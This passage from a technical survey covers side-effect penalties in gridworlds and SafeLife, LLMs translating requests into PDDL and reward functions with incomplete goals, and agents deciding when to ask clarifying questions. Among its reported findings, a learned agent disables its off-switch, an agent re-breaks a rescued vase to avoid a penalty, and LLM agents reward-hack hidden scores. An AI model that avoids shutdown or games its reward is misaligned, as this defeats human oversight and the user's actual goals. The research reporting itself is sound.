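*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0),

where the sum covers every state *x*, |*S*| is the number of states, and *R*(*s*; *x*) is higher the more easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, failed the box test. The agent can push the box back from the right, but it then stands on the other side of the box, so this penalty treats both pushes as equally irreversible. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led to near-optimal behaviour.

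### The choice of baseline

Using the starting state as the baseline is the obvious choice, but it can penalize the agent for changes that would happen without it. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, no state that contains it can be reached again. Relative reachability and attainable utility both penalize the agent for this loss when the baseline is the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt.

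Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted causes a different problem. An agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a change. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt to undo that change.

AUP avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Turner and colleagues tested different baselines in five small grid worlds. The version of relative reachability they used compares the outcome with that of never acting and penalizes only losses of reachability.

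| Test | No penalty | AUP | AUP, starting-state baseline | AUP, never-acting baseline | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the box movable | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Don't bump into a person | fails | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Leave the off-switch working | fails | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Rescue the vase and leave it safe | passes | passes | passes | fails | fails |
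| Don't stop a moving pallet | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because avoiding shutdown gives the agent more options, and the version tested doesn't penalize gaining them. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices. AUP itself passed all five only with an accurate model of the world. A version that learned without one disabled the off-switch.

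Even AUP's baseline can give odd results. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road with coffee in the car. Doing nothing would crash the car and spill the coffee anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

Too strong a penalty can prevent the agent from completing its task. In the AUP tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer attain any other reward. The fraction in the penalty was then 1, so the agent received 1 − λ for reaching the goal and never went there when λ was above 1.

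Penalties also discourage changes that the user wants. In a test by Shah and colleagues, a toy train would stop without a new battery, and the robot's reward depended only on the door. Relative reachability penalized using the battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. The researchers' own method inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, because she had used up one battery and the train was still running. However, relative reachability protected a faraway vase that the robot broke under their method, because the penalty did not depend on evidence that Alice cared about the vase.

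### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test for side effects, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent earns a reward for building or removing some patterns, but the reward doesn't depend on the fragile green patterns nearby. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks, using a single extra reward that a neural network derived from random exploration. It compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone.

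| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, with more green cells nearby | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about equal |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the three static tasks, though they earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, they usually earned none. As Turner and colleagues increased λ, the AUP agent became more conservative and eventually stopped moving.

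*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) objects that such measures work only in relatively simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the full state. The method is not confined to tiny grids, since SafeLife has billions of states, but SafeLife is still a grid with a short list of moves. Some recent work applies the general idea to language-model agents, which choose their actions by generating text. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces AUP's extra rewards with scores from other models and adjusts the penalty's strength automatically.

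### The box and the lava with current models

Language models are trained on text about vases and lava, so they might fill such gaps from general knowledge. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash a version of the box test. The short route earns 45 points, but a hidden penalty reduces its true score to 35. The safe route earns 43 points and has no hidden penalty. The models learned how boxes move, but not that a box in a corner was a problem.

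| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6, visible and true score | Gemini 3 Flash, visible and true score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt to reach the target efficiently | 44 and 38 | 45 and 35 |
| Reflecting on the visible score after each round | 45 and 35 | 45 and 35 |
| Reflecting with danger warnings | 43 and 43 | 43 and 43 |

These are medians over three runs. Reflecting on the visible score didn't help and, for Claude, made the true score worse. In the last row, the models also received one bit per step indicating whether the step had been dangerous. From this they wrote their own rule, that boxes are "directionally hazardous: entering from the north is dangerous". But the warnings came from the hidden score, so someone or something still had to recognize the harm. When 10% of the safe steps also produced a warning, Claude's true score fell back to 35.

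Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models text versions of similar tests without stating the goal. In the box test, true scores were 6 to 10 points below visible ones. In a test where the lava moves, the models recognized it as lava, which Alice's robot could not do. Three of the four still scored between −34 and −55, while a good score is about 40. GPT-5-mini, for instance, sometimes misjudged where the safe gap was and walked into the lava. These models are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

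The missing goal explains only part of such failures. In a boat-racing test, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a true score of −9, which rose to 22 when the prompt included an instruction to complete laps. The version that reasons at length scored 48 without that instruction. Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, which raised the visible score but left the true score unchanged or lower.

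In more realistic settings, nobody can list every side effect in advance, even when grading an agent. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore adds a separate check of everything the agent did, to catch side effects such as unrequested items in a shopping cart.

*Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve vision-language agents on simulated household tasks with hazards. The agents caused harm in 35% to 41% of the hazardous episodes, depending on the wording of the instruction. The prompt included a statement that the scene was real. Without it, the agents often concluded that a baby in the scene was a doll and continued the task.

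## Language models that write the formal task: planning files from incomplete descriptions

A language model can also translate a user's plain-language description of a task into a planning problem or a reward function, which a planner or learning algorithm then uses to choose actions. The user does not need to learn a formal language, but this also means that the person who knows what the task requires no longer writes the formal goal and may never read it.

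In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, in which the model writes two files in PDDL. The *domain file* lists the kinds of fact and the actions, and the *problem file* lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. A planner searches for a plan, and a separate program, the *validator*, steps through the plan to check whether it reaches the goal. If something fails, a controller picks one of 21 routines, most of which repair the files or the plan, and the planner tries again. The loop stops at the first valid plan or after a fixed number of attempts.

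A requirement can go missing because the user leaves it out of the description, the model leaves it out of the files even though the user stated it, or the domain file has no symbol for it. The validator can't catch any of these omissions because it checks the plan only against the generated files.

### Why a weak goal passes

If the full goal is a set of facts *G* and the model writes a goal *G*′ that contains only some of them, every plan that achieves *G* also achieves *G*′. Leaving out a goal fact therefore cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable, but it may make an unsolvable one solvable. Nothing in a loop that stops at the first valid plan prompts the model to restore the missing fact.

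Mistakes that add requirements are easier to notice. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farina recipe in which step 3 must come before step 1. GPT-5-mini recorded this but also made step 1 a precondition of step 3. Neither step could start, so the planner returned an error instead of a plan.

### The chocolate cake

Another example is a recipe for eggless chocolate cake. It has five steps, which can overlap, and the task is to finish them all as early as possible.

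| Step | Minutes | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whisk flour, cocoa and sugar | 5 | step 3 |
| 2. Preheat the oven | 15 | none |
| 3. Sift the dry ingredients | 3 | none |
| 4. Grease the pans | 2 | step 2 |
| 5. Mix the wet ingredients and bake | 45 | step 1 |

The best schedule takes 3 + 5 + 45 = 53 minutes, with the oven and pans prepared in the meantime. The prompt included an instruction to give each step its own completion fact, from *s1_done* to *s5_done*, and to put all five in the goal so that the planner couldn't skip any. The goal the model wrote contained *s5_done* but not the other four. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the planner can reach *s5_done* without producing the intermediate results.

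If the goal is only *s5_done*, the planner could skip preheating the oven and greasing the pans. Baking needs *s1_done*, whisking needs *s3_done*, and sifting needs nothing, so the plan is to sift, whisk and bake. This takes 53 minutes, the same as the correct schedule, so checking the total time would not reveal the problem.

The printed files are stricter than this. The goal contains a second set of markers, *step_done*, for all five steps, so the planner still has to run every action if each action sets its own marker. GPT-5-mini's version of the baking action also wrongly requires the oven and the pans to be ready first. That mistake happens to prevent the skip, but it delays baking until minute 17 and lengthens the schedule to 62 minutes.

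The user's description was complete in this example, so the gap arose entirely in translation. To see how common such gaps are, Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 35B A3B on 600 tasks of this type, each with 5 to 100 steps. Each model wrote a schedule directly, wrote PDDL files for a planner, and wrote a specification for the constraint solver CP-SAT.

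| Average over four models | Schedule written directly | PDDL files | CP-SAT specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete goal | 38.6% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Correct number of actions | 61.3% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Required orderings recorded | 61.1% | 10.4% | 99.2% |
| Correct total time | 40.8% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Correct schedule overall | 39.3% | 5.2% | 94.2% |

At every size, at least 99% of the PDDL goals were incomplete. The models nearly always wrote the right number of actions in the files, but the goals didn't require all of them. The total time was right in 45.0% of results and the schedule was correct in only 5.2%, so many results had the right total time but the wrong structure, as in the plan with the cold oven. Since only 0.5% of the goals were complete, some incomplete goals still led to correct schedules, and the share of plans that skipped steps can't be inferred from the 99.5%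 of goals that were incomplete.

The 0% for CP-SAT follows largely from its format, which has no separate goal to leave incomplete. The model lists the actions, their durations and their order, and the solver schedules everything on the list. This suits a task that consists of doing every listed step, but it would not help the tea-making robot, which has to choose between actions.

In a further experiment, the models extracted a plain list of actions, durations and orderings, and an ordinary program converted the list into PDDL. The share of correct schedules rose from 0.1% to 79.3%. The models could evidently find most of the information in the text, but failed to distribute it consistently across preconditions, effects and goals when they wrote the PDDL themselves.

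### Files that parse, files that work and files that match

The cake tasks have a known correct answer, which makes weak goals easy to count. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, separate the checks that a working system can make from those that need an answer key. Their models receive a correct domain file and write only the problem file. It passes if it meets four conditions:

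1. A program can parse it.
2. It uses only declared objects and facts that exist in the domain.
3. A planner finds a plan, and the validator accepts it.
4. A *critic*, which is another call to a language model, finds that the file fits the description.

If a file fails, the model receives feedback and gets up to two attempts to repair it. The researchers then compare the result with a reference file, ignoring differences in object names. The results below are for GPT-4.1-mini without a worked example in its prompt.

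| Test set | Parses | Solvable | Passes all checks, before and after repair | Matches the reference, before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 100% | 65% | 33%, 50% | 18%, 20% |
| AutoPlanBench: blocks, gripper, floor tiles | 100% | 96% | 65%, 77% | 84%, 84% |
| AutoPlanBench: depots, logistics, satellites | 97% | 67% | 40%, 42% | 67%, 57% |
| Problems with durations or numbers | 100% | 55% | 35%, 50% | 0%, 0% |

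Nearly every file parsed, so the parsing check was not very informative. The feedback used for repair could measure only whether files were accepted. Repair raised pass rates on the checks by up to 17 percentage points, but it hardly brought the files closer to the reference, and in the third row it moved them further away.

A mismatch doesn't prove that a file is wrong, because two files can describe the same task differently. Rosa and colleagues therefore treat the last column as a measure of how well a model reconstructs the reference. The same gap appeared with stronger models. Given one worked example, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed all the checks on at least 97% of problems in every test set, but on the problems with durations or numbers, they matched the reference only 13% and 22% of the time.

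The critic is the only one of the four checks that reads the user's description, so its accuracy matters a great deal. The researchers judged 24 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 files it had accepted didn't fit the description, and 8 of the 12 it had rejected did fit. In one wrongly rejected file, a crate was "clear" while standing on another crate. The critic treated this as a contradiction, although "clear" in that domain means only that nothing is on top of the crate.

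One of the wrongly accepted files concerned a planetary rover. The description included a request to collect a soil sample, send the data and "minimize the recharge counter". The generated file set the counter to zero and put the soil data in the goal, but left out the line that makes the planner minimize recharges, so a plan could recharge the rover any number of times. Leaving a weighted preference out of the disk agent's instructions has a similar effect, because every plan remains valid but the plans are no longer ranked.

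Repair can work well when the system knows which part to change. Zhang and colleagues also tested kitchen tasks in which new orders, deadlines or equipment failures arrive during the work. When the models rewrote the whole CP-SAT specification after each event, 46.1% of the schedules were correct. When they changed only the affected constraints and left completed and running actions fixed, 84.5% were correct. In these tests the event identified the new requirement, but a repair process has no such information about a requirement the user never mentions.

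### Actions described in a sentence

Writing the domain file is harder, because the model has to supply the preconditions and effects as well as the goal. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) study this for drones in *SPAR*. They call an action's description incomplete if it doesn't explicitly list each precondition and effect.

The descriptions are short. One says that a drone can move between two positions if they are connected, and that this uses one unit of energy. Most readers would assume that the drone needs at least one unit of energy to move and that it is no longer at the old position afterwards, but the description doesn't mention either.

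SPAR generates one action at a time. It finds a similar action in a library of examples and prompts the model to identify the objects involved, what must be true of each beforehand, and what changes for each. A program checks the syntax and returns any errors. The researchers corrected the remaining syntax errors by hand, then tested the domains on 270 problems from 30 drone domains. With GPT-4.1-mini, a planner could solve 95.19% of the problems, about 14 percentage points more than with a basic prompt.

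Huang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the plans would work. They therefore add two tests against a correct domain file, running the generated domain's plans in the correct domain and the correct domain's plans in the generated one.

A hypothetical example shows why both directions matter. A drone has two units of energy and must make three moves, with a charger at its first stop. Suppose the generated *move* action lacks the energy precondition.

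| Plan | In the generated domain | In the correct domain |
|---|---|---|
| Move, move, move | works | fails at the third move |
| Move, charge, move, move | works | works |

The generated domain accepts the correct plan, so it passes the second test, but its own shortest plan fails the first. In all of SPAR's results, the generated domains did better on the second test than on the first. This could be because their actions tended to lack preconditions, but that is a guess, since the researchers don't break the failures down by cause.

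They also found that step-by-step reasoning without a relevant example slightly lowered the scores on both tests, although they say such reasoning helped the planner solve more problems. Adding relevant examples improved all three measures. The study shows that a model with suitable examples can fill in many of the missing details, but it doesn't measure how much the omissions reduce performance, because it doesn't compare complete descriptions with incomplete ones.

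### Rewards written from a short description

In reinforcement learning, the formal task is a Markov decision process, and a language model has to write its states, actions, reward and stopping conditions. In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026) test this on simulated robots. A request to make a humanoid walk forward without falling leaves open, for example, how long it should walk, which direction counts as forward and how far its body must drop to count as a fall. In one of the paper's versions, the answers are 16 seconds, the simulator's *x*-axis and a height below 0.6 metres.

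The ARPG system divides the work among several language-model agents. They write the parameters, objective, variables and constraints, in that order, then combine them into states, actions and rewards. If an agent reports low confidence in its part, another agent checks that part against a list and returns it for correction. A learning algorithm then trains the robot, and the finished controller does not use a language model.

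The researchers gave five systems a detailed description of the humanoid task and a shorter one without the explicit cues. Each system had ten trials per description. A trial counted as a success if the decision process was valid and fitted the task.

| System | Detailed description | Underspecified description |
|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
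| GPT-5.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Codex did much better with the short description than with the detailed one. Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that a short description lets it rely on general knowledge about walking robots, while a long one adds distractions and constraints that are hard to combine. Each score comes from only ten trials, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.40 to 0.89 for a score of 0.7 and from 0.02 to 0.40 for a score of 0.1. Codex's improvement is probably real, but ARPG's lead over Codex on the short description could easily be due to chance. ARPG also used an older model for the short description than for the detailed one.

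The scores in the table are for the written task, not for walking. With the detailed description, ARPG wrote a valid task in nine of ten trials, but only four trained robots met the standard for walking. Claude Code's programs ran without errors in nine trials but never produced a successful robot. Code can run and still specify the wrong task, just as a planning file can have a solution and still be wrong. In some of Claude Code's humanoid rewards, forward speed counted only to the extent that the robot was upright and facing the right way, so a robot just beginning to learn got little reward for moving.

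In ARPG's runs with the short description, most corrections concerned the objective and the variables, the parts that depend most on what the user means. In an audit of 50 humanoid runs, correction fixed 130 faults on the checklist but introduced 30 new ones.

### When common sense is enough

The results for SPAR and the humanoid support the idea that a pretrained model can supply what people leave out. In both cases, the missing information was largely standard. Drones need energy to fly, and nearly everyone who wants a walking robot wants it upright. The criteria for the humanoid task are also mostly standard, so a conventional guess had a good chance of matching them. A model could likewise add the missing fact that tea needs water.

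General knowledge is much less useful for facts about one person or one kitchen. A model may know that fresh tea leaves usually taste better, but not whether this user is saving them for guests. Adding *good-tea* to the goal or leaving it out would each be a reasonable guess. Rosa and colleagues leave underspecified descriptions to future work, so their high pass rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come from descriptions that already contain most of what the planning file needs.

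Current systems are often designed to guess what the description leaves out. In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), the prompts for revising a PDDL file include an instruction to propose a subgoal or infer what is missing when the problem may not be solvable with the given information. One routine in Mangannavar and colleagues' system adds missing facts to the initial state, based on the user's text. In the study by Rosa and colleagues, the critic is prompted to favour accepting a file that matches any one plausible reading. This avoids needless rejections, but an ambiguous request can pass without anyone learning that it was ambiguous.

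A wrong guess about the initial state can do more damage than a weak goal. Suppose the user does ask for good tea, but the model writes an initial state in which the robot is already holding the good leaves. The planner then returns a one-action plan, *brew-good*. The goal is complete and the plan is valid, but the robot can't carry it out because it has no leaves to brew.

Once the model has written a guess into a PDDL file, the guess looks the same as a fact from the user. The file has no field for where a fact came from, and the planner treats every fact the same way. Models also don't reliably decline to write a goal when they should. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that they wrote goals even for wishes that the domain couldn't properly express, even though the prompt offered the answer "Goal cannot be expressed".

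Translating the formal goal back into plain language would let users check it without reading PDDL. The goal translator in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) produces a plain-language version of each formula, although the researchers switched the translator off in their user study. This kind of check works better for catching wrong facts than missing ones. A user who reads "there must be tea" can confirm that this is correct without noticing that the tea leaves are missing.

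ARPG keeps a log of every intermediate decision, so an expert can find the assumed fall height and change it. A planning system could also mark its guesses as doubtful, as Nguyen and colleagues marked the gripper's possible preconditions. The planner could then prioritize plans that work whether or not a guess is right. A model that can identify the missing fact could prompt the user for it before writing the file.

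## Asking for the missing detail: household robots and tool-using agents

A user asks a robot for "the cup", and the kitchen has a red one and a green one. The robot can guess and risk being wrong, or it can interrupt the user to ask. The standard rule is to ask when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

*Value of Information* (2026) applies this rule to agents built on language models. Let *b* be the agent's belief, which gives a probability to each thing the user might mean, and let EU(*a* | *b*) be the expected utility of action *a* under that belief. Each possible answer *y* to a question *q* would change the belief to *b*ᵧ. The value of the question is

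VoI(*q*) = Σ *P*(*y*) max EU(*a* | *b*ᵧ) − max EU(*a* | *b*),

where the sum covers all the answers and each maximum covers all the actions. The first term is the average result of the best action after hearing the answer, and the second is the result of the best action now. The agent subtracts the cost of asking and picks the question with the highest net value. If no question has a positive net value, it acts.

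Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the user means the green cup. Bringing the wrong cup has a penalty of 10, and asking a question has a penalty of 2. The best guess is the green cup, with an expected penalty of 0.3 × 10 = 3. A truthful answer reduces that penalty to zero, so the question is worth 3, or 1 after subtracting the penalty for asking. The robot should therefore ask, though small changes to these numbers can reverse the decision.

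| Situation | Expected loss from guessing | Expected loss after the answer | Net value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of green | 3 | 0 | 1 | ask |
| 90% chance of green | 1 | 0 | −1 | bring green |
| 90% chance of green, but a mistake costs 50 | 5 | 0 | 3 | ask |
| 70% chance of green, but the user answers wrongly one time in ten | 3 | 1 | 0 | either |
| 50% chance of green, but the user would accept either cup | 0 | 0 | −2 | bring either |

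The idea is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the value of information to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) cites Horvitz's principles for interactive systems, one of which is to use dialogue to resolve uncertainty about the user's goals while considering its downsides.

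### Answers that change the action

In the last row of the table, the robot is as uncertain as it can be about which cup the user has in mind, but the answer wouldn't help. A method based on information gain might still ask which cup, because it chooses the question whose answer would reduce uncertainty most, regardless of the answer's effect on the task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to such methods.

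The REVOIR system estimates the value of a question by simulation. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. For each candidate question, the system simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and scores the best action it could then take. On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It did about 6 percentage points better than a baseline that always asked.

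REVOIR also considers acting first and letting the user correct the result. If the user can send the robot back for the other cup, and a wrong guess then carries a penalty of 4 instead of 10, the expected penalty for guessing is 1.2, which is less than the penalty of 2 for asking. In question-answering tests that allowed corrections, REVOIR often found that asking had no advantage. This reasoning doesn't apply to the agent that deleted a thesis, because the user's correction would come too late.

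The estimated value of a question depends on the list of possible intentions. If any tea would satisfy every intention on the list, the estimated value of asking which tea to use is zero, however much the actual user cares.

### Learning to ask about the right cup

The robot in the first example already knew about both cups. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ask-to-Act, a test in which the robot has to find them first. In a simulated home, a user asks the robot to put "the cup" on the coffee table, but wants one particular cup. The robot sees only through its camera, so it must explore, notice that several cups fit the request, and ask yes-or-no questions about colour or type, location and size.

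The researchers trained a small vision-language model with reinforcement learning. At each step it chose one of 116 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple, or wrote a question. Its reward was

*r*₁[task completed] + *r*₂[subgoal reached] + *r*₃[useful question] − *r*₄[question over budget] − *r*₅,

where each bracket is 1 if the description is true and 0 otherwise, and *r*₅ is a small charge for every step. By default, the budget is the smallest number of questions that could identify the object. A second language model, which had access to the simulator's data and knew which cup the user wanted, worked out the subgoals and the best sequences of questions. If all four cups are on the same table, for example, "Is it the red cup?" may earn a reward, but "Is it on the table?" does not.

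The tests used homes the robot had not seen in training. In the "new tasks", it also had to ask more questions than before, for instance to distinguish three or four similar objects instead of two.

| Method | Success in new homes | Success on new tasks | Questions asked, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, complete text description of the home | 56.1% | 47.3% | 3.2 and 2.3 |
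| The same, with worked examples | 96.2% | 94.7% | 2.3 and 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text description of what it has explored, with examples | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 and 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 and 1.1 |
| Small model trained on example runs | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 and 0.8 |
| Small model trained with reinforcement learning | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 and 2.5 |

Reinforcement learning had the highest success rates of the methods that had to explore. GPT-4o did better only when it was given a complete description of the home and worked examples, and its success rate fell by 34 to 46 percentage points when it had to explore. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding out what there is to ask about.

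The trained robot asked relevant questions, but typically asked about five when two would have been enough. Ramrakhya and colleagues also use a score that gives less credit for a success the further the number of questions is from the minimum. On new tasks, the robot scored 32.4% on this measure, almost the same as GPT-4o with a text description of what it had explored (32.2%). Success rates rose when they trained robots with larger question budgets. Every task needed at least one question, so the test doesn't measure whether the robot would avoid asking questions after a clear request.

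The reward for useful questions was essential. The robot never succeeded when rewarded only for completing the task, and adding a reward for subgoals raised its success rate to just 34.9% on tasks in new homes and 16.5% on new tasks. But a robot learning in a real home would have no second model that already had information about which cup the user wanted.

*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2022; first released in 2021) is a forerunner of this work. In it, a simulated robot searches a house for an object and can ask an assistant to describe the robot's current location, describe the goal or suggest a nearer subgoal. Each request or move carries a penalty of 0.01, and stopping carries a penalty equal to the remaining distance to the goal. The robot learns what to request from these penalties, without imitating human questions.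 Nguyen et al. point out that people rarely need to ask "what objects are next to me?", while a robot with poor vision might.

In unfamiliar houses, the robot found the goal in 3.0% of attempts on its own and in 19.8% when a learned policy chose its requests. A robot that made the same average number of each kind of request, but mostly at random times, found the goal in 12.7% of attempts, so part of the gain came from asking at the right moment. The learned policy asked about the goal once, at the start, and asked for subgoals mostly in the middle of the search.

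### A threshold with a guarantee

The 70% in the cup example has to be estimated, and a language model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses past cases to set the confidence threshold. In one example, a user asks the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

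A language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and a program adds E for "an option not listed here". The program then reads the probability the model gives to each letter and keeps every option above a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, a person chooses among them.

The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for building sets that contain the right answer with a chosen probability. The researchers collect *N* example scenarios with known correct options. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means the model did badly. To keep the failure rate below ε, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position

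⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If that score is *q̂*, the threshold is 1 − *q̂*. With 19 scenarios and ε = 0.15, for example, the position is 20 × 0.85 = 17. If the 17th score is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2. A model that gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one keeps both, so the robot asks.

The set then contains the correct option in at least 85% of new scenarios on average. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct step. To turn the guarantee about the set into a guarantee about the task, they need four assumptions:

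- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.
- The person answers correctly when the robot asks.
- The text given to the language model describes all the relevant objects.
- The robot can carry out the chosen action.

KnowNo can reach its target success rate even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. With GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, it still reached the target by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the main model, PaLM-2L.

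In tests of KnowNo on a real robot in an office kitchen, the robot had an acceptable plan in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, it completed 51%. Ren and colleagues also compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options until their combined probability is high enough. For the same rate of acceptable plans, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for the simpler rule.

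KnowNo doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. If the model gives 0.85 to the metal bowl and 0.1 to the plastic one, only the metal bowl passes the threshold, and the robot puts it in the microwave without asking. Under a value-of-information rule, the robot would ask which bowl to use if the possible fire were harmful enough to justify the question.

### Choosing the right question

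An agent that knows something is missing must also work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that lack one piece of information. Its planning problems are written in PDDL and involve stacks of blocks. Some facts about the initial state are unknown, and learning one of them, such as whether block D is on block B, would settle which plan is shortest. The model picks a question from a list that also includes "No questions needed", which is the right answer for some problems.

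The researchers also gave the models complete versions of the problems, to see whether they chose badly only because they couldn't plan. In a separate test, the models could answer "not sure" instead of giving a plan, and "not sure" was the correct answer for 41.8% of the problems.

| Model, without examples or a prompt to reason | Right question, all planning problems | Right question, problems it could solve when complete | Answered "not sure" |
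|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 53.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 33.4% | 0.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

The models often chose the wrong question, even on planning problems they could solve when no information was missing. Prompting Claude to reason step by step raised its scores to 34.0% and 43.4%. On school mathematics problems with one missing number, the best models chose the right question more than 90% of the time, but those problems had far fewer questions to choose from.

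The gap between solving and asking seems even wider for logic problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one complete version of each of the 1,150 problems but chose the right question for only 37.4%. Luck could have raised the solving score, which weakens the comparison. The model had to solve only one of each problem's complete versions, and each answer was either true or false, which is much easier to guess than a whole plan.

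Li and colleagues ran these tests between June 2024 and March 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. They found that an ordinary search program, looking up to ten steps deep, chose the right question for 93.9% of the planning problems. A system that has translated a request into PDDL might therefore do better to let a search program choose the question. The program could check which unknown fact would change the plan, provided the PDDL files mark that fact as unknown.

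### Rewarding questions for what they reveal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a small language model as a *clarifier*, which watches another agent use software tools and can put a question to the user after each tool call. If *x* is the conversation so far, *Q* the question, *A* the answer and *G*\* the user's true goal written out in *L* tokens (pieces of words), the reward is

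(1/*L*) [log *P*(*G*\* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G*\* | *x*)].

The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal easier for the model to predict. For example, if the typical probability per token rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the reward is log(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.18. The reward is zero if the clarifier asks nothing, and it can be negative if the exchange is distracting. The simulated user gives details only in response to specific questions, because otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards by asking vague ones.

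The researchers trained it only on retail tasks. They then tested it with five different agents on simulated customer-service tasks, including airline tasks, which were new to it.

| Clarifier | Success, retail | Success, airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 24.5% | 0 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.9% | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| Trained Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 29.9% | 1.2 |

The smaller, trained model asked fewer questions and helped more. But there were only 50 airline tasks, so the gain of 5.4 points is less than three tasks per agent. To measure how much one agent could gain from better questions, the researchers also gave it the user's full intent at the start. It then succeeded on 18.0% of tasks, compared with 17.8% with the trained clarifier and 15.4% with no clarifier. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than missing information.

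When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions the agent could ask, its success rate rose from about 15% to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that redundant exchanges distract the agent.

This reward counts details of the goal even if they wouldn't change what the agent does, which is the weakness Nguyen-Hien and colleagues criticize. It also requires the true goal during training, which is available in a simulation but not from a user who hasn't fully stated it.

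### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent may report low confidence because the request is incomplete or because the task is hard, and asking the user a question helps mainly in the first case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore uses a prompt, with no training, to have the agent rate both its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at each step. The uncertainty rating runs from 0 if the goal is fully specified to 1 if critical details are missing, and the agent asks the user for clarification when it is 0.5 or more.

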